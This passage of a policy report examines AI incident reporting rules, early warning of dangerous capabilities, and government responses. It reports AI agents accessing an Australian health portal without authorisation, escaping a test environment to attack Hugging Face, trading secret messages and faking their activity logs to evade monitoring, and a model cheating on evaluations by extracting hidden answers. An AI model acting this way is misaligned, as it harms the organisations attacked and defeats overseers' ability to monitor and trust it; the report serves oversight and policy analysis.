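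California also accepts reports from the public, through a confidential portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The statute requires the office to review developers' reports but only allows it to review the public's. It should review both, since a victim's report could be the first sign of an incident that the developer hasn't noticed.

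### The deadlines compared

| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | In force |
| California, SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | In force |
| California's expert advisers | No details yet | 48 hours | Recommended in November 2026 |
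| New York, RAISE Act | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | For developers that signed the Code |
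| Australia | No details yet | "Rapidly" | Proposed |

The Code allows more time to report a death than a power cut, probably because a failure of critical infrastructure can spread while officials wait, whereas connecting a death to a model may take a week of investigation. The Code also counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a company would have to tell a European regulator within five days about a theft that SB 53 might never require anyone to report.

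A short deadline means the first report will contain mistakes. The Code therefore calls for updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to. If California adopts the 48-hour limit that CalMatters describes, it should also make follow-up reports compulsory. Otherwise it will get reports sooner, but they will be less complete.

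### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The next table assumes that each deadline applied to OpenAI and ran from when the company learned of the incident.

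| Deadline | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if OpenAI learned on 31 August | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August | 1 September | No |
| 48 hours | 3 August | 2 September | No |
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on 26 August or later |

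The 24-hour rule would probably not have applied, because nothing suggests the incident put anyone's life at risk. A serious breach of a European system would probably have come under the Code's five-day tier.

The longer delay came before any of these reporting deadlines would have started to run. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn what its agent had done, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Even if it had reported within an hour of learning, Australia would still have waited more than six weeks to be told.

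SB 53 would almost certainly not have covered the incident. Nobody died or was injured, and opening files on a statistics portal does far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to California. The statute lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments, so Australia might not have been told.

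The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it released the recommendations of a Rapid Review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to Piper Alderman, the review made 18 recommendations, which include:

- considering compulsory safety reports, with a time limit, on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents caused by AI agents;
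- exploring legal protection for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
- considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and has started work on them. Much of the wording, such as "consider" and "explore", commits it to very little, but the scope is sensible. A rule about misaligned behaviour would cover an agent that got into a government system but did no damage, a case SB 53 misses. The government also plans a separate law, with its own regulator, under which incidents would be notified rapidly, but it has not yet defined "incident" or "rapidly".

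### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of the safeguards that would normally stop them. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. The attackers gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials.

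| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity, as it later acknowledged |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack but could not identify the attacker |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed this publicly |
| 10 August | A state official told a California hearing that SB 53 had not required a report |
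| 26 August | METR published its findings |

OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after tracing it, which would have met every reporting deadline that starts at discovery. But OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. If the victim had been a small firm with no security team, it might never have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI's reporting deadline might never have started.

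If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, reporting depends on how well the developer monitors its own models, and the developer has an incentive not to look for incidents. Similarly, Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

The starting point can matter more than the length of the deadline:

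| Start of the clock | 48-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack ends (13 July) | 15 July | 16 July | 28 July |
| The victim's announcement (16 July) | 18 July | 19 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI traces the attack (20 July) | 22 July | 23 July | 4 August |

It would be fairer to count the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident, or of facts that would make a reasonable person suspect one, than from when the incident happens, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a test of this kind. After 16 July, any developer that had been running hacking agents that week had good reason to check its logs.

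Such a rule might also have covered the warning signs in May. If they were enough to create a reasonable suspicion, a report filed 15 days after 31 May would have arrived on 15 June, three days before the Medicare incident and 26 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how serious the signs looked at the time, because METR's investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded.

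The other remedy is to require monitoring. According to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI asked the state to require companies to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI has its own reasons to ask, since the rule would make its rivals bear the same costs, but the proposal is right. Without a duty to monitor, an honest company that watches its agents closely will file the most reports and look the most dangerous.

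SB 53's definition fits this attack better than it fits the Medicare case, but still not well. Jonathan Snow, an official at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. No one was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Sixteen days later, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for tests covers those designed to bring out "this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue that METR's findings made the attack reportable, if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Cal OES apparently kept its position, and its spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

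By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act. It notes that OpenAI did disclose the attack to the European AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One possible gap is an attack by a model that a company has never put on the European market, since the Act's main duties depend on a model being placed there. One of the two models in OpenAI's test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

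### Who should see a report

Kolt and colleagues think a government body that receives reports needs enough security to protect them, staff who can understand them, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few agencies have all four, so they suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of report. For example, a report of an escaped hacking agent would go to a cybersecurity agency, and a report of a model that helped someone with a pathogen would go to a biosecurity agency. This makes sense if a single office receives all the reports and forwards them, so that a company with 48 hours to report doesn't lose hours working out which agency to call.

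Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, the government, other developers and independent experts would all see reports of harms, near misses and safeguards. Only the government would see commercially sensitive details, such as a model's design or how the company trained it. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part.

This principle of reciprocity works well for sharing detailed lessons but badly for urgent warnings. If agents escape through a flaw in software that many laboratories use, a laboratory that has never filed a report needs the warning just as much as the others, and warning it benefits the public. The warning also has to go first to whoever can fix the flaw, because announcing it widely before the fix is ready would help attackers.

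SB 53 does not provide for the state to share incident reports with other developers. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the list of people the state may send them to excludes the rest of the industry. Even if a developer filed an excellent report on an escape from a flawed test environment, its nine competitors could go on running the same environment. The state could partly fix this without changing the law by publishing short alerts that don't identify anyone.

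### Whether a report can be used against its author

A company that reports an incident may hand evidence to people who want to sue it. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, refers to losses of control that the company reported. The state may be right to sue, but lawyers at other companies will probably respond by advising them to disclose as little as the law allows.

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which protect companies from legal liability for taking part in the reporting system, and point to existing ones in environmental and financial regulation. For a voluntary system, they suggest removing the developer's name from the reports that rivals and outside experts see, while the government keeps the full version. They also suggest a kind of bond, which developers would pay when they join and get back gradually if they report in good faith. Three of the ten authors did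 the work at Google DeepMind, and a safe harbour suits developers. That is a reason to keep it narrow, though it doesn't make it a bad idea.

Australia is considering a narrower version. Its existing "limited use" protections restrict how regulators can use certain information in enforcement. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government extend them to information that frontier companies voluntarily disclose about unauthorised activity. The Rapid Review also recommended exploring similar protections. The government's announcement of its planned law didn't mention such protections.

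Aviation has had a system like this for fifty years. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the ground on the same approach after the same misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the reports. The system works like this:

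1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA's analysts read it and contact the reporter if they need to know more.
3. They remove anything that identifies the reporter and return the part of the form with the name on it, which serves as proof of filing.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It publishes wider lessons for everyone.
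5. If the FAA later finds a violation, it generally waives the penalty for a reporter who acted unintentionally and filed within ten days.

The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents immediately to a different body. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

AI regulators could copy this division. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the regulator by a strict deadline, with no immunity. They would report near misses to a separate body that can't punish anyone, and a prompt report couldn't be used against the company that made it. Regulators could still act on evidence they found elsewhere, so reporting misconduct wouldn't guarantee a company immunity.

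Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report about agents that escaped a hacking test in July would effectively identify the company, and Kolt and colleagues concede that outsiders may sometimes identify a developer from the tests it ran. In AI, protection from penalties therefore matters more than anonymity. Engineers could also be allowed to file near-miss reports themselves, as pilots do, which would help when a company prefers not to know about a problem. Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is in aviation or AI, because some people and companies report far more readily than others.

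### What California has received

The number of incident reports developers have filed under SB 53 is not public. Cal OES must send the legislature its first yearly report by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will cover the incidents the office has reviewed, anonymized and combined. If developers have filed only one or two reports, the office may be unable to say anything useful without revealing who filed them.

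There is reason to expect very few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local notes that the law didn't require companies to report the unauthorised access that agents from Anthropic and Meta gained to other organisations' systems. It also didn't require a report of a May incident in which agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI took over a German website. All of these incidents became public in other ways.

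On 18 September, Newsom asked experts how to widen the definition to include losses of control. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) adds that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The experts recommended wider reporting two months later. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, also co-wrote the Kolt paper.

### Signs of failure

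A reporting threshold is too high if officials learn about incidents mainly from newspapers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53's threshold as high. An official can check in an afternoon whether it is too high by listing the ten most serious incidents that became public in the past year and counting how many the law required anyone to report. If the count is zero or one, a lack of reports doesn't indicate how safe the models are.

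If the threshold for a reportable incident is too low, important reports will be hard to find among the minor ones. As a rough illustration, if ten developers each filed 80 reports a year, about the number of losses of control at OpenAI, and an analyst needed two working days for each, the office would have 1,600 days of work a year. That would require seven or eight people, which is affordable. If the law also required a full report on every attempt that safeguards blocked, and each developer had 2,000 of those a year, the office would need about 180 more analysts. Developers should instead report blocked attempts as monthly totals and file full reports only when the pattern changes. A growing delay between when reports arrive and when someone reads them is a sign that the office is receiving too many.

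The last way reporting can fail is that the office receives the right number of reports and does nothing with them. According to the Ziosi report for Carnegie, how to triage incident information is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Yet SB 53 requires a report to include only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It doesn't require the cause, the safeguards that failed or what the developer has changed since. It also doesn't require the date of discovery, so officials can't tell from the required items alone whether a developer met the 15-day deadline. Cal OES could add all of these items to its form now.

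An auditor should ask the office for the last five incident reports it received and find out what happened after each one. Ideally, an analyst read the report the same day, noticed that two companies had lost control of agents in the same way, and warned the others within a week. If the office only recorded the reports in a spreadsheet, reporting has not made anyone safer, even though the companies have met their duty.

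## Detecting dangerous capabilities early

Even an office that acts on every incident report learns of a danger only after a model has done something. A capability warning system measures what models can do, so it can raise an alarm before an incident. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but regular tests of how well agents break out of closed networks might have shown months earlier that such an attack was becoming possible. The drawback is that these warnings are predictions and may be wrong.

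### Five steps

1. Choose the dangers.
2. Choose at least one indicator for each danger.
3. Set a warning threshold well below the level at which the capability becomes dangerous.
4. Measure on a schedule, and again whenever a developer has a much better version.
5. Send the findings to people who can act on them.

The table gives some examples, with invented thresholds.

| Danger | Indicator | Warning threshold | Who could act |
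|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a company network without human help | Length of the attacks it completes, in hours of expert work | 4 hours, if 20 hours is the danger level | The national cybersecurity agency |
| A model helps a novice make a pathogen | How much further novices get on harmless laboratory tasks with the model than with a search engine | A clear gain on any one task | The health department and companies that make DNA to order |
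| AI speeds up AI research | How fast a developer's models improve | 1.5 times the earlier rate, if 3 times is the danger level | No obvious agency |
| A developer loses control of a model | How often agents cross a boundary the developer meant to hold | A rise in two successive quarters | The developer, but no obvious agency |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

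Officials should set thresholds before they see test results, because they may be tempted to raise a limit that a popular model has just crossed. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, wants developers to report "precursory" capabilities, those that lead up to dangerous ones, as soon as they identify them. A developer following this advice would report a model that can complete a four-hour attack, even though such a model may do little harm.

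### How early the warning has to come

The lead time depends on how fast the capability grows. If it doubles every T months, the danger level is D and the warning threshold is W, then:

lead time = T × log₂(D / W)

If a capability doubles every four months, a warning at half the danger level gives four months' notice. A government that needs nine months' notice has to allow for 9/4 = 2.25 doublings. Since 2^2.25 is about 4.8, it must set its threshold at about one-fifth of the danger level. In the network example, that means a warning at 4.2 hours instead of 10.

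Measurement also takes time. If an institute tests every three months, a model could cross the threshold the day after a test, and no one would notice until the next test. If the results then take a month to reach a minister, the delay is up to four months, and a warning at half the danger level may give no lead time. To be sure of nine usable months, the government must plan for 13, which puts the threshold at about a tenth of the danger level, or 2.1 hours.

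| Doubling time | Lead time from a warning at half the danger level | Threshold for 9 months, no delay | Threshold for 9 months, 4-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 46% | 32% |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 27% | 15% |
| 4 months | 4 months | 21% | 11% |
| 2 months | 2 months | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The threshold in the last row is too low to be useful. It is 1.1% of 20 hours, or about 13 minutes, and many harmless models would cross it. When progress is that fast, the government gains more by shortening the nine months it needs than by lowering the threshold.

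A threshold can also become too high if the capability starts growing faster. Suppose officials want nine months of warning and set the threshold at 46% of the danger level because the capability is doubling every eight months. If the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, the same threshold gives only 5.3 months of warning. Officials therefore need to recalculate their thresholds whenever they revise the trend.

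### False alarms

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. So 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, would be dangerous.

| Models flagged, out of 1,000 | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
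| By one test | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| By two independent tests | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| By two tests that always agree | 45 | 95 | 32% |

If a second test of the same quality also flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 81%, provided the tests are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely. But requiring both flags raises the share of dangerous models missed from 10% to 19%.

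AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. At that rate, and on the assumptions above, one test would flag about two models a year, most of them safe, and miss a dangerous model about once in 13 years. Requiring two flags would cut the alarms to fewer than one a year but miss a dangerous model about once in seven years. It makes sense to act on one flag for small steps, such as a second test, and to require two for more burdensome ones.

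Independence is hard to obtain because testers share tools, access and blind spots. When METR (2026) re-estimated the abilities of 14 models in January, it used Inspect, a testing framework that AISI built, so a fault in Inspect could mislead both organisations. Outside testers also depend on the developer for the model and for time with it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and another tester with the same access might run out of time on the same hard tasks. Testers may also share a blind spot, because a model that recognises one organisation's test as a test may well recognise another's.

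The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation, so an official should count it as one piece of evidence rather than two. Two methods with different weaknesses would confirm a result better than two similar sets of questions. For biology, an institute could combine a written test of the model with a laboratory trial of novices.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

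A correct result is useless if it stays with the person who found it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a reporting system for abilities that can serve both attack and defence. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after interviewing 66 experts. It has three roles:

- Finders discover the capability. They include developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers.
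- A coordinator, preferably inside the government, receives their reports, judges how urgent they are and passes them on.
- Defenders reduce the danger. They include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and companies that make DNA.

The design adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. The design works only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it, so it matters who learns of the capability first.

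O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the test and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Officials and the company then use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

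The story's happy ending depends on defenders having that year. AISI's measurements in 2026 suggest that openly available models match the best closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, so defenders might have about half that time.

People who discover dangerous capabilities also have reasons not to report them. Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets, and someone who tests whether a model can reveal nuclear secrets could break the law if it does. Many of the experts complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could lead companies to report too much if they fear liability, or too little if they are unsure whether legal protections cover them.

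One proposal was for Congress to create a coordinator for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities and to strengthen the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Without a coordinator, whoever finds a dangerous capability chooses whom to warn, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### A proposal borrowed from bank supervision

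Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time and missed risks building up across all of them. The international Basel III rules that followed require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and let supervisors tighten requirements during a credit boom. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the same approach to AI that developers use internally.

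Mehta keeps the finders, coordinator and defenders, and adds measurements that determine how strict a developer's safeguards must be. The main one is effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), an estimate of how much a misbehaving model could affect:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model. A and R both range from 0 to 1.

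In Mehta's example, a developer trains an internal research agent with 3×10^26 FLOP. The agent has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15×10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so Mehta uses the upper ends of the ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. That raises the ECAR to 6.4×10^25, above the 5×10^25 threshold, so the incomplete disclosure puts the agent in the strictest tier.

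Two further measurements affect the safeguards. One counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from insiders and testers with limited access. The agent's 1,680 hours count as 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer must then isolate the agent from outside networks, stop adding users and pay for an independent evaluation.

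The weights and thresholds are not calibrated. Mehta calls them illustrative and wants a pilot to set them. Calibration matters because small changes alter the result. If the upper estimates were 0.80 for autonomy and 0.20 for reach, the agent's ECAR would be 4.8×10^25 and it would not fall in the strictest tier.

The relative scale causes a more serious problem for early warning. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as any seen so far, the first agent's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although it would be just as dangerous. A warning indicator shouldn't fall because other models have become more dangerous, and a fixed scale would prevent this, though Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry.

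The proposal to look for patterns across developers is more useful, and it doesn't need the formula. If the same trick defeats two companies' safeguards within a few weeks, or several companies cross a threshold in the same quarter, a coordinator could notice the pattern when no single company would. Mehta admits that the comparison with banking is imperfect. Auditors can't check a model's capability against a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure.

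### What the cyber and software trends show

AISI's estimates of cyber ability are among the best real indicators of a dangerous capability. For each task, AISI records or estimates how long a human expert would take. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes with 80% reliability, which it calls a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the trend changed:

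| When | AISI's estimate |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The horizon doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | It has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| After tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Both models are well above either trend, and AISI can't tell whether a faster one has begun |

Suppose the best model in November 2025 had been at a quarter of some danger level. An official using the eight-month doubling estimate would have expected models to reach that level in March 2027. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have reached it around the end of August 2026, more than six months sooner.

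The February estimate didn't depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out. It still failed to predict the results of the next two models. A trend fitted to past results is a reasonable basis for a budget, but officials shouldn't rely on it to give them the full lead time.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also came close to the top of the scale. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A much stronger model would get the same score, so the indicator would not show the improvement when officials most needed to see it. AISI limits the computing power each model may use per task, partly to keep the results measurable. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. An institute can use the limited test to follow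 the trend, but it also needs to test models without the limit to judge the danger.

Testers should start building harder tasks long before models can complete the old ones. If new tasks take six months to build and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, work on a successor to a 12-hour test should begin when models can complete tasks of about 4.2 hours.

Sudden jumps in capability are harder to plan for. Suppose the warning threshold is at half the danger level, the best model is at 40% of the danger level, and its successor is three times as capable. The successor is at 120%, so it crosses the warning threshold and the danger level at the same time. If the largest plausible jump is a factor of five, the threshold must be at one-fifth of the danger level or lower to guarantee that some model sets off the warning before any model is dangerous.

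Capabilities can also jump without a new product. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the later version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI would have missed this if it had tested only the earlier version.

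METR measures something similar for software work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months and gives it some independent support, because METR uses different tasks. By May 2026, however, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

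Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts, so no single figure was trustworthy. The cheating was still informative, because a model that breaks the rules of a test might break other rules too.

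METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

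In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and he says the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. The gap is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily discard failed attempts and needs only one success. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its results may overstate the danger to a well-protected company.

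### The time before open models catch up

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so its developer can't monitor or block the people who use it. The interval between a closed model and an open one of equal ability therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk on cyber tasks. Open models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind. It performed about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and about as well on simulated network attacks as one from November 2025. These figures cover only cyber, so they don't show how much time health officials would have to prepare for a biological capability.

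A government that needs nine months to prepare and starts when a closed model comes out would be two to five months late. It can gain time by learning of the capability during training, or by giving defenders early access to the closed model. If someone steals the weights, there is no time left to prepare.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their jumps in capability in April 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, as they did earlier, they would match those two models between August and November. UK AISI warns that the earlier gap doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce these jumps. It and CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open model from July, was still significantly below the newest frontier models. But one weaker model in July is poor evidence about what came later, so defenders should plan for the shorter, four-month gap.

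Cost also matters. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

### Monitoring computing hardware and internal use

Computing power gives an earlier signal than any test, since a developer has to secure the chips before it can train the model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A government could therefore track chip sales and require large data centres to report very large training runs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud providers keep records and look for breaches of reporting duties, much as banks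 check customers for money laundering.

Officials who know about a training run know when to have testers ready, even though they can't yet know what the model will be able to do. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants much stricter monitoring because he wants to preserve governments' ability to halt AI development, but a warning system can tolerate more gaps.

Monitoring can fail in several ways. Smuggled chips don't appear in sales records, and a developer might spread one training run over many small sites. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few chips compared with 10,000 or more, so monitoring large data centres won't reveal most misuse. Barnett also cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today,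 training an equally capable one next year would take about 33,000 at the low estimate and fewer than 1,700 at the high one.

Internal use deserves particular attention because AI that speeds up AI research would shorten every other lead time. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. A longer METR investigation followed in November. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.)

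If a capability that doubled every four months sped up by the same factor, it would double every two months, and the threshold for nine months' warning would fall from 21% of the danger level to 4.4%. Given the range for that factor, the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration is likely to last. Zvi adds that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A government that tests only public models would therefore notice it late.

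A legislature could require developers to disclose how much computation they use for automating AI research. Suppose a company reports 3% of its total in January, 6% in April and 12% in July. At that pace the share would reach about half by the following January, and officials could ask questions well before then. Companies should also disclose the absolute amount, because a company that doubles its data centres can double the computation it uses for this work while the share stays the same.

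The spending figure would be easy to manipulate because the company would decide how to classify ambiguous work, such as an agent repairing software that serves both customers and researchers. It also doesn't measure the quality of the research. Officials would need a common definition, the power to check records, and a measure of results such as METR's estimate of the speed-up. Keeping the reports confidential would avoid intensifying the race between close rivals.

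### Warnings that nobody owns

Most governments have a cybersecurity agency, so it is clear where a warning about hacking should go. O'Brien and colleagues found no equivalent agency for deception or for models that act on their own. The Federation of American Scientists warned in 2024 that unless responsibility for each type of threat is clear, defenders may not have enough time to prepare.

Health departments have expertise in biology, but War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about AI-related biological risks. Without one, officials may have to decide who can see a report, and under what legal protection, only after it arrives.

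Delays in passing a warning between government bodies use up lead time just as slow testing does. For example, an institute might find in March that a model hides its actions from its developer. It tells the cybersecurity agency, which decides three weeks later that no attack has occurred and forwards the report to the technology ministry. The ministry has no technical staff, so it asks the institute for advice in May. If the warning gave four months of lead time, half of it has passed and nobody has decided how to respond.

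An auditor can find such gaps by asking, for each indicator, who receives a warning, who covers for that person during a holiday, and what they may do without anyone else's approval. If an indicator has no named person, assigning one should come before improving the test.

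## Acting on a warning

People appointed to receive warnings may have no power to act on them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raised this problem about President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report safety test results to the government. It observed that "early warning helps little if there can be no response to it" (CSET, 2024), and urged Congress to put the reporting rules into law and consider adding powers to act on the reports.

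The authority to order a model shut down is of little use without a plan for doing it. An official who has never discussed a shutdown with the developer will spend the first hours finding out whom to call and what a shutdown involves for a model that serves millions of customers from several data centres.

### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | What it achieves | Who could bring it about in December 2026 |
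|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Shows whether the warning is real | The European Commission can demand answers; US institutes mostly rely on agreements with developers |
| Give defenders early access | Lets them repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model | The developer, by choice |
| Require added safeguards | Keeps the model in use at lower risk | The Commission; in California, the company under its own framework |
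| Restrict release | Limits how many people can misuse the model | The Commission; the US government has used export controls |
| Order a shutdown | Stops the model wherever the developer controls it | No US official has a power designed for this, though a court might order it |

Officials can begin with a mild response and move to a stronger one if it fails, provided they have time. They would have time for questions and early access if they were warned that a model may be able to attack hospitals next spring, but not if a model were already inside a hospital's network.

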